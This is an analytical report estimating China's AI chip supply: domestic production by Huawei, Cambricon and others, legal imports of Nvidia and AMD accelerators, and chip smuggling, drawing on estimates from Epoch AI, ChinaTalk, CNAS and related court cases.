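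This is broadly consistent with SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast that Huawei would be able to make only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, because that forecast assumed Huawei would have to rely on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, at 240,000. The rest of its total comes from the stockpile, smuggling and a chip that doesn't need standard HBM.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which Epoch AI notes is close to its own estimate. This agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it seems, because both figures depend on Huawei's plans. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PR chips that Huawei was aiming for, according to Tom's Hardware.

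Other forecasts are lower. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. That would mean 800,000 to 1 million chips, depending on how many of the other dies went into single-die 910Bs. Bloomberg's research arm described the report as unconfirmed, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. It must define these more narrowly than IDC does, because its growth rate of 136% implies only 900,000 such chips in 2025.

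The 950DT is the most doubtful part of the 1.5 million. Huawei scheduled it for the fourth quarter. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki gives a production goal of about 100,000 950DTs for late 2026. This is weak evidence, but if it were right and the rest of Epoch AI's estimate held, the total would be about 1.3 million.

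### Launching chips sooner

Huawei has brought forward the launch of the Ascend 960 on its production roadmap. In September 2025, it planned to follow the 950 with the 960 in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later (TrendForce, *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026*, 2025). In 2026, it split the 960 into two models, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026).

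An earlier launch doesn't mean Huawei will make more chips, and the company admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 while using the same SMIC process as for the 950. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will have to put more silicon into each chip, with larger dies or more of them. If so, it will get fewer chips from each wafer.

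### Cambricon: a count from company accounts

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes the number of units it sells. Its 2025 annual report gives 117,436, but this includes small "edge" chips for use in devices outside data centres. Epoch AI separates the two in four steps:

1. Sales rose by 201.57% in 2025, so Cambricon sold about 38,943 units in 2024.
2. Production rose by 409.84% to 127,673, so it made about 25,042 units in 2024. Epoch AI takes these to be Siyuan 590s, the company's main accelerator, because other estimates put 2024 shipments of the 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. That leaves 13,901 edge chips.
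3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 came from about 7,204 chips.
4. 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

The second step is the weakest, because the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products. But an error there would change the estimate little. Even if every unit sold in 2024 had been an edge chip, the drop in edge revenue would imply about 20,000 edge chips in 2025, leaving 97,000 accelerators.

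Prices provide a check on Epoch AI's estimate. Cambricon earned 6.48 billion yuan from its data-centre products in 2025, which on that estimate is about 58,800 yuan for each 590. Reported market prices were 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, and large customers would normally get a discount. In 2024 the biggest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of revenue. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 chips that year, or 80% of the estimated total. IDC's figure for 2025, about 116,000, is only 5% above Epoch AI's.

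Huawei isn't listed and publishes no comparable unit count, so nobody can do the same calculation for its Ascend chips. Cambricon's accounts also show how far production and sales can diverge in a year, with about 10,000 more units made than sold in 2025.

Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 units, according to Bloomberg. That would be more than four times its 2025 sales. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) mentions that the company's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened, which makes the target look optimistic.

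### Alibaba, Baidu and the smaller makers

The next table compares IDC's figures for 2025 with the cumulative totals that ChinaTalk compiled, several of which run only to mid-2025. The IDC figures for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are calculated from their rounded shares of the Chinese total.

| Maker | Shipped in 2025 (IDC) | Cumulative chips (ChinaTalk) | Cumulative H100e (ChinaTalk) |
|---|---|---|---|
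| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | Not given | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 50,000 | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | Not given | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | Not given | 12,000 | 2,300 |

The two sets of figures don't always agree. IDC's figure for MetaX's shipments in one year is far higher than ChinaTalk's figure for the company's whole history. MetaX may have grown very quickly in the second half of 2025, or IDC may count weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. ChinaTalk's total for Cambricon is about 35,000 chips higher than the sales Epoch AI derived for 2024 and 2025, but it may include older models or sales in early 2026.

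ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's, total 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about half of the chips but 78% of the computing capacity, so an error in its count affects the total much more than errors in the counts for all the small designers.

Many start-ups also make AI chips in smaller numbers. GMT8 Press' *At least nine Chinese AI chip companies have shipped over 10,000 units* (2026) counts orders as well as deliveries toward each company's total. The companies' production plans can't simply be added together, because many of them need the same scarce production lines. According to Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry*, advanced foundry capacity is reportedly allocated centrally, with Huawei first in line, followed by companies such as Cambricon and T-Head.

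### Does memory really hold Huawei back?

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would be less than 4% of that, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its total could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

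CFR reaches a similar result without modelling memory. It multiplies an assumed number of chips by the performance in each company's roadmap. In its median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026 and has under 3% of Nvidia's computing output. In its high case, Huawei makes 2 million chips and has 4%.

But CFR's starting point was too low. It described 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. CFR attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which looks like its 2026 forecast with the wrong year. CFR's "aggressive" case for 2025 is close to what most analysts now think happened. Its conclusion still holds, because even its high case leaves Huawei far behind.

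Huawei's executives are more confident. Tao said in August 2025 that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to largely overcome US limits. In the autumn of 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That may be true, but it doesn't show that Huawei's output is large, because US controls have restricted Nvidia's sales in China.

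Nvidia's Jensen Huang also told Yahoo Finance in August 2025 that some Chinese AI chip companies were having record years. Cambricon's revenue did grow more than fivefold in 2025, but to less than $1 billion, while Nvidia took in $33.8 billion from data-centre computing in a single quarter. Huang was arguing at the time for permission to sell in China, a market he valued at $50 billion, so he had good reason to present Chinese rivals as a threat.

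There is a better case that outsiders underestimate the capacity of the factories themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and that Huawei was preparing three plants whose combined output would exceed SMIC's on comparable lines. SemiAnalysis calculates that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM to match its supply of dies. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. But SemiAnalysis says memory is the bottleneck, so its high estimate of wafer capacity doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's low estimate of finished chips.

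Analysts disagree most about how fast China can make HBM. CXMT already makes a lot of ordinary memory and could convert more of its production lines to HBM. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT would go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of 2026 and that a finished accelerator appears five months after its memory wafer enters production. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Ascends with Chinese HBM by three quarters. If CXMT had expanded much earlier in the year, Huawei could have made several hundred thousand more chips.

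Recent reports support Epoch AI's caution. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory. Two months later, according to Popa, Reuters' sources said that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, and that limited production would start by the end of the year. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose. CXMT may be making more of an older type that the 950DT could also use, but if that older memory were plentiful, these companies would have little reason to raise prices so sharply.

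A memory shortage explains the limited supply of the 950PR less well. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses memory similar to the kind found in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Under the worked example's assumptions, 750,000 of these chips would need only about 3,000 wafers a month, or 5% of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. Yet Tom's Hardware reported that 750,000 chips would not meet demand. If Huawei has both the memory and the customers, something else must be limiting production, perhaps poor yields on SMIC's newer process or a shortage of packaging. Or the chip may use a special memory that is scarce, since Huawei calls the memory self-developed HBM.

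A teardown of Huawei's 910C revealed TSMC dies and Korean memory. Taking apart the newer 950PR and 950DT could show whether Huawei has found a Chinese supplier or is still using foreign parts. Reliable yield figures for SMIC's newer process would show whether wafers are as plentiful as SemiAnalysis believes.

Huawei's shipments in 2027 will be a stronger test, because Epoch AI expects the foreign HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. If shipments of chips with HBM then fall to roughly what CXMT and XMC can support, memory was the main limit. If shipments keep growing and teardowns find Chinese memory, analysts have underestimated China's HBM capacity. If they keep growing and teardowns find Korean memory, smuggling is larger than Epoch AI assumes.

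## How many foreign chips did China buy legally?

Chinese customers have legally bought about 2 million foreign accelerators since 2020, almost all from Nvidia, according to ChinaTalk's count. These chips amount to about 460,000 H100e, roughly half of what ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers. The count leaves out Nvidia's H200, which Washington now licenses for sale to China.

### Revenue divided by price

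Nvidia doesn't publish the number of chips it sells in each country, but as a listed company it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk uses, converts that revenue into chips:

Chips = compute revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Compute revenue is what Nvidia earns from AI chips and servers. It leaves out most of the cables and switches, which Nvidia reports separately as networking. For the H20, the calculation looks like this:

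| Period | Compute revenue | H20 share | H20 revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 to Jan 2025 | $102.3 billion | 13% | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million |
| Spring 2025 | | About 13% | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 0.40 million |
| Total | | | $17.9 billion | $12,000 | 1.49 million |

ChinaTalk's estimate is 1,495,352 chips, or about 224,000 H100e. The chip count comes from a model, so its last five digits mean little.

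The prices are the least certain input. Epoch AI took them from press reports and gives a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. The count would be 1.24 million chips at the top prices and 1.79 million at the bottom prices. The share matters less, since raising or lowering it by one percentage point in the first period changes the count by about 84,000.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million. That agrees with the table, though the analysts probably started from the same revenue and similar prices. Epoch AI's estimate of 213,000 H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus also fits within the total, since it would be a seventh of all H20s sold.

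### How well does the method work?

Epoch AI checked its model against a public statement by Jensen Huang about Nvidia's shipments through October 2025. Huang gave a figure of 4 million chips for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and his statement implies 3 million for Blackwell. The model's estimates are 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, about 15% too low.

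The Hopper check is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit the number of chips Huang disclosed. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI had allocated about $126 billion to Hopper. Both of Huang's totals exclude China, so they test the general method but not the H20 count.

Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the price of a bare chip can overstate the number of chips sold, because some of that revenue comes from complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than its eight chips, so the count would be 38% too high if Nvidia sold every chip this way. But other companies assemble most of the servers, and Epoch AI calculates that the extra parts made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023.

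A country's share of revenue can also mislead, because a seller may assign revenue to the country where it sends the invoice, which may not be where the chips end up. An order billed to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could be missing from China's share, while chips billed in Beijing and installed in Malaysia would be included. This is a small problem for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, and a larger one for the A100, which it sold around the world.

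### ChinaTalk's count, chip by chip

| Chip | Seller | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 582 |
| Total | | 1,966,141 | 462,724 |

The H800 accounts for only 6% of the chips but a quarter of the computing capacity. Chinese buyers also paid much less for that capacity, about $30,000 per H100e compared with about $80,000 for the H20, at Epoch AI's prices. However, many of them wanted the H20 for its memory.

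The MI308X figure is probably too high. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts it as 0.66 H100e, more than four times its figure for the H20. That would make the MI308X twice as fast as the A800, which the United States had already banned for being too powerful. If the MI308X is as fast as an H20, the total falls by about 17,000 H100e, or less than 4%.

ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, because nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly how many went to China. Epoch AI's Nvidia data start in 2022, so if ChinaTalk took its A100 count from there, the count leaves out any that China bought in 2020 and 2021. On the other hand, ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have failed. Some of the early ones must have by now, since Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years.

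Legal imports are the most certain part of ChinaTalk's total. The sellers publish audited accounts, and three of the four Nvidia models were made for China, so ChinaTalk doesn't have to guess how many of those went elsewhere. The top of the interval for legal imports is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with about twice for Chinese-designed chips and far more for smuggled ones.

### The H200: many licences, few deliveries

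China does not necessarily buy the chips that Washington allows it to. After Washington let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. That is about 4,400 chips.

The H200 matters much more because its peak speed is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. According to records released by a US House committee, the Commerce Department licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). This is consistent with Reuters' report that ten Chinese companies had approval and James's understanding that each could buy up to 100,000. But the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

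By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants the country's companies to depend less on American technology. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and they wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

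Beijing also required companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, James reported. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At their rated 700 watts, these chips alone would draw 420 MW, more than twice the estimated IT power of Horinger.

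Few H200s have reached mainland China. On 14 July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. By November, one of Reuters' sources said that "several" major internet companies had about 10,000 each. If "several" means three to six, that makes 30,000 to 60,000 chips, plus small numbers that arrived through intermediaries.

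Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on legal purchases. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. At Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 109,000 H200s. If the price also included the 25% US tariff, it would be 64,000 to 87,000. Some may still be in Hong Kong, so the mainland total is unlikely to be much above 100,000.

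These sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would be worth $13 billion to $18 billion. Sales in earlier quarters can't easily explain the difference, given what Kessler told Congress in July. Nvidia or its server makers may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the anonymous sources may have overstated the number. The revenue is better evidence of how many chips Chinese customers have paid for, because Nvidia's interim chief executive reported it to investors.

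Mainland prices also suggest that H200s are scarce. By the end of October, a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, roughly four times what Nvidia usually charges, although the price includes the server's other parts and nobody has confirmed a sale at that level. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a 21 October university procurement result listing two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each. Buyers would have little reason to pay so much if hundreds of thousands of H200s had entered the country.

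A weaker Nvidia product could become the next large legal import. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more cards than all the foreign accelerators in ChinaTalk's count, and each lists for about the price of an H20. These are only orders so far, and even if Nvidia delivers the cards, they may not appear in chip counts like Epoch AI's, which covers only Nvidia's flagship AI chips.

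### A forecast that expected far more

In early 2026 the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that legally imported Nvidia H200s would supply about 60% of the computing capacity China would acquire that year. Huawei chips made in China would supply about 25%, and the rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei Ascend chips made illegally abroad. Grunewald put the total at the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia Blackwell B300 chips, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000.

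If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, like the similar B200, the forecast totals about 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 from H200s and 200,000 from Huawei chips. By early December, 30,000 to 60,000 H200s had reached the mainland, about a tenth of the number forecast. The US government didn't cause the shortfall, since by May it had licensed nearly twice as many chips as the forecast required.

The forecast was also far too low for Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei's 2026 output is more than four times Grunewald's figure. With that estimate and the forecast's 120,000 H100e for the remaining sources, China would acquire a little over a million H100e in 2026, and H200s would provide 3 to 6% of it. The total is within Grunewald's interval, but the mix is very different. Huawei may fall short of that output, but not by enough to bring the H200 share near 60%.

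Using the forecast as data could overstate how much computing power China acquired. Adding 480,000 H200s to ChinaTalk's legal imports would give about 940,000 H100e, but deliveries so far support only 490,000 to 520,000. The predicted shares would produce a larger error, because if Huawei's 880,000 H100e were 25% of the total, China would have acquired 3.5 million H100e in 2026, more than three times the sum of the separate figures. Subtracting the missing H200s wouldn't be enough to correct the forecast, since companies that couldn't get them had more reason to buy Huawei chips, use smugglers or rent computing abroad.

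ChinaTalk avoided this problem by leaving out H200 orders that were still pending. Its total for legal imports now needs to rise by only 6 to 13%. But if there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing could quickly more than double China's legally imported computing capacity by letting them in.

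## How many chips were smuggled into China?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is more than the roughly 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counts as legal imports. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Smuggling would be a secondary source of chips at the low end of that range, but would have supplied most of the AI computing capacity in the country at the high end. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

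Nobody publishes accounts of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimates the flow at two points: diversion, when chips leave the lawful supply chain outside China, and resale, when buyers in China get them, usually from a dealer. The two estimates would match if both were perfect, but their medians are 530,000 H100e for diversion and 700,000 for resale.

### Adding up the known cases

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 that Epoch AI found in indictments and investigative journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

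| Case | Chips | H100e | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | $140 million |
| Eight others | 13,000 | 13,000 | |

The first two cases make up almost 90% of the computing capacity, and neither chip number is a direct count. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other men sold the company's servers to Chinese customers through an intermediary in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this sum corresponds to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, at an average of about $31,000 per chip.

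Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing capacity to Chinese customers, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in a data centre that Nvidia didn't know about.

### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did too. It then discounts all the allegations for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that journalists and investigators have found.

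Epoch AI runs this as a Monte Carlo simulation, but using the midpoint of each range gives a similar result:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| The ten smaller cases, in full | 30,000 |
| Sum | 191,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy discount | 153,000 |

Dividing 153,000 by the detection rate gives the total:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled |
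|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 H100e |
| 80% | 191,000 H100e |

The highest and lowest results are close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle result is somewhat above Epoch's median of 530,000, probably because a simulation with skewed inputs gives a different central estimate from a calculation with midpoints.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is a guess. Epoch AI bases its median of about 25% on research into other hidden offences, which found detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Epoch AI's range is 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note. With 60% as the upper limit, the lowest total in the table would be 255,000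 H100e.

Using a single detection rate for all cases may also be misleading. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people and paperwork than smuggling a suitcase of chips, so investigators are more likely to find it. If they have already found most of the big schemes, the undetected ones are mostly small, and the true total is lower than this method's estimate. But some large investigations may not be public yet.

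New cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In early October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). At the Supermicro case's average price, that is about 17,000 H100e. Adding it to the list and dividing by 25% would raise the total by 54,000 H100e. But Epoch AI's estimate already allowed for undetected smuggling, which may include these servers. If so, the case should raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged.

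### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate doesn't need a detection rate for individual schemes. It uses the number of dealers in China and the amount each one sells:

Chips smuggled per year = dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of chips that pass through dealers

Estimates of the number of dealers are based on news reports. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 dealers and contacted 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting.

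Sales per dealer are much less certain. Many sellers told reporters that they had dozens of chips a month, one described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI estimates a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer a year. It allows for larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped exports of the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in that period, almost $400 million of it through one seller, Gate of the Era.

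The midpoints of the 2024 ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and end users arrange the rest themselves, which brings the total to about 146,000. Its published estimate for 2024, which also draws on the diversion cases, is 169,000.

Some of these sales could be counted twice, because two dealers may offer the same chips or one may sell to another before they reach a user. The method also produces very high totals when both the number of dealers and the sales per dealer are high. With 150 dealers selling 12,000 chips each, the total would be 1.8 million in one year, nearly half of the Hopper chips that Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China. The simulation should rarely produce totals this high, but such combinations help explain why the resale interval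 extends to 2.3 million H100e.

### Why the combined estimate is so close to the higher one

When Epoch AI combines the two estimates, it gives more weight to diversion because some diversion cases come with specific quantities. But the combined median of 660,000 H100e is much closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000. This is partly because both simulations produce a few very large values, and averaging one of these with an ordinary value still gives a large result. Epoch AI acknowledges that this pushes the median up.

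Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. The combined lower end is 290,000, higher than that of either the diversion estimate (180,000) or the resale estimate (230,000). This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated, and they may not be. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

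Epoch AI says the total is "almost certain" to be higher than 300,000 H100e. The combined interval roughly supports that, but the diversion estimate alone leaves a substantial chance of a lower total.

### Three estimates, with shared inputs

The other two main estimates come from the think tank CNAS and from ChinaTalk. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined.

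| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e | 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 | | 312,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e |
| Both years | | 452,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e |
| 90% interval | 13,000 to 599,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians are reasonably close, but ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates both rely on CNAS's. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and modelled only 2025. Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's, using the same range for the number of dealers in 2024 and nearly the same range for their sales. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, some of that error carries over into the other two estimates.

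ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as one H100e, but about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's speed. The table therefore lists the CNAS figure as 103,000 H100e. With CNAS's mix of chips, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

ChinaTalk's interval is probably too wide for its own assumptions. ChinaTalk adds the lower ends of the intervals for the two years, then does the same with the upper ends. This is correct only if the errors in both years always go in the same direction. An estimate that is far too low for one year could be about right for the next, so the interval for a sum is normally narrower.

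The two later estimates also depend on the same court case, the Supermicro indictment of March 2026. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to the indictment, and the case accounts for half of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI arrives at an even higher figure for 2025, mainly because it assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200.

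CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 advertisements for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who gave their stock listed an average of about 1,200 chips per server advertisement and 400 per card advertisement. Multiplying these averages by the number of advertisements of each type gives about 98,000 chips on sale. CNAS warns that some of the advertisements were probably fake and that large deals would not appear on such sites. It treats the search as evidence that a market exists, not as a measure of its size.

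CNAS's earlier work shows how hard smuggling is to predict. In October 2023 its researchers gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high. CNAS also has a reason to stress the size of the problem, because it uses its estimate to argue for a 64% increase in the budget of BIS, the agency that enforces the controls. But its case for better data doesn't depend on the exact number.

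### What is alleged, admitted and proved

The best-supported quantity on Epoch AI's list is the 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global. It is also one of the smallest, at 0.6% of the list's total. About 9,000 more H100e come from journalists' interviews with brokers and buyers, including one who calls himself William and arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips.

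Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the authorities call a "fixer", was the first defendant in the Supermicro case to plead guilty. Constantin reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

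Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers went to China, but it doesn't establish how many. Prosecutors say the intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and allege that most of them went on to China, but the only specific amount they give for China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. At the case's average price, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e, a fifth of what Epoch AI lists for Supermicro before applying its discounts.

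The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that it was leading a criminal investigation of the company. 黃 (2026) notes in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that the two departments announced no charges and did not say how many chips were involved or what they were worth. Six days later the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not say that any diversion had occurred. Singapore's prime minister said the country was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

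Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The result could change the national estimate considerably, because dividing by the detection rate magnifies every case. At a 25% detection rate, the simplified total of 612,000 H100e would fall to 435,000 if the census found all 50,000 missing chips outside China, and rise to 790,000 if investigators established that all of them had gone to China. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, its findings would need outside confirmation.

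Li Ming and Aperia, the next two entries on the list, are probably a single case. Their combined value is $390 million, the same amount as in a Singapore prosecution that CNAS mentions. Singapore charged three men with fraud in that case, and a conviction wouldn't necessarily show that the servers had reached China.

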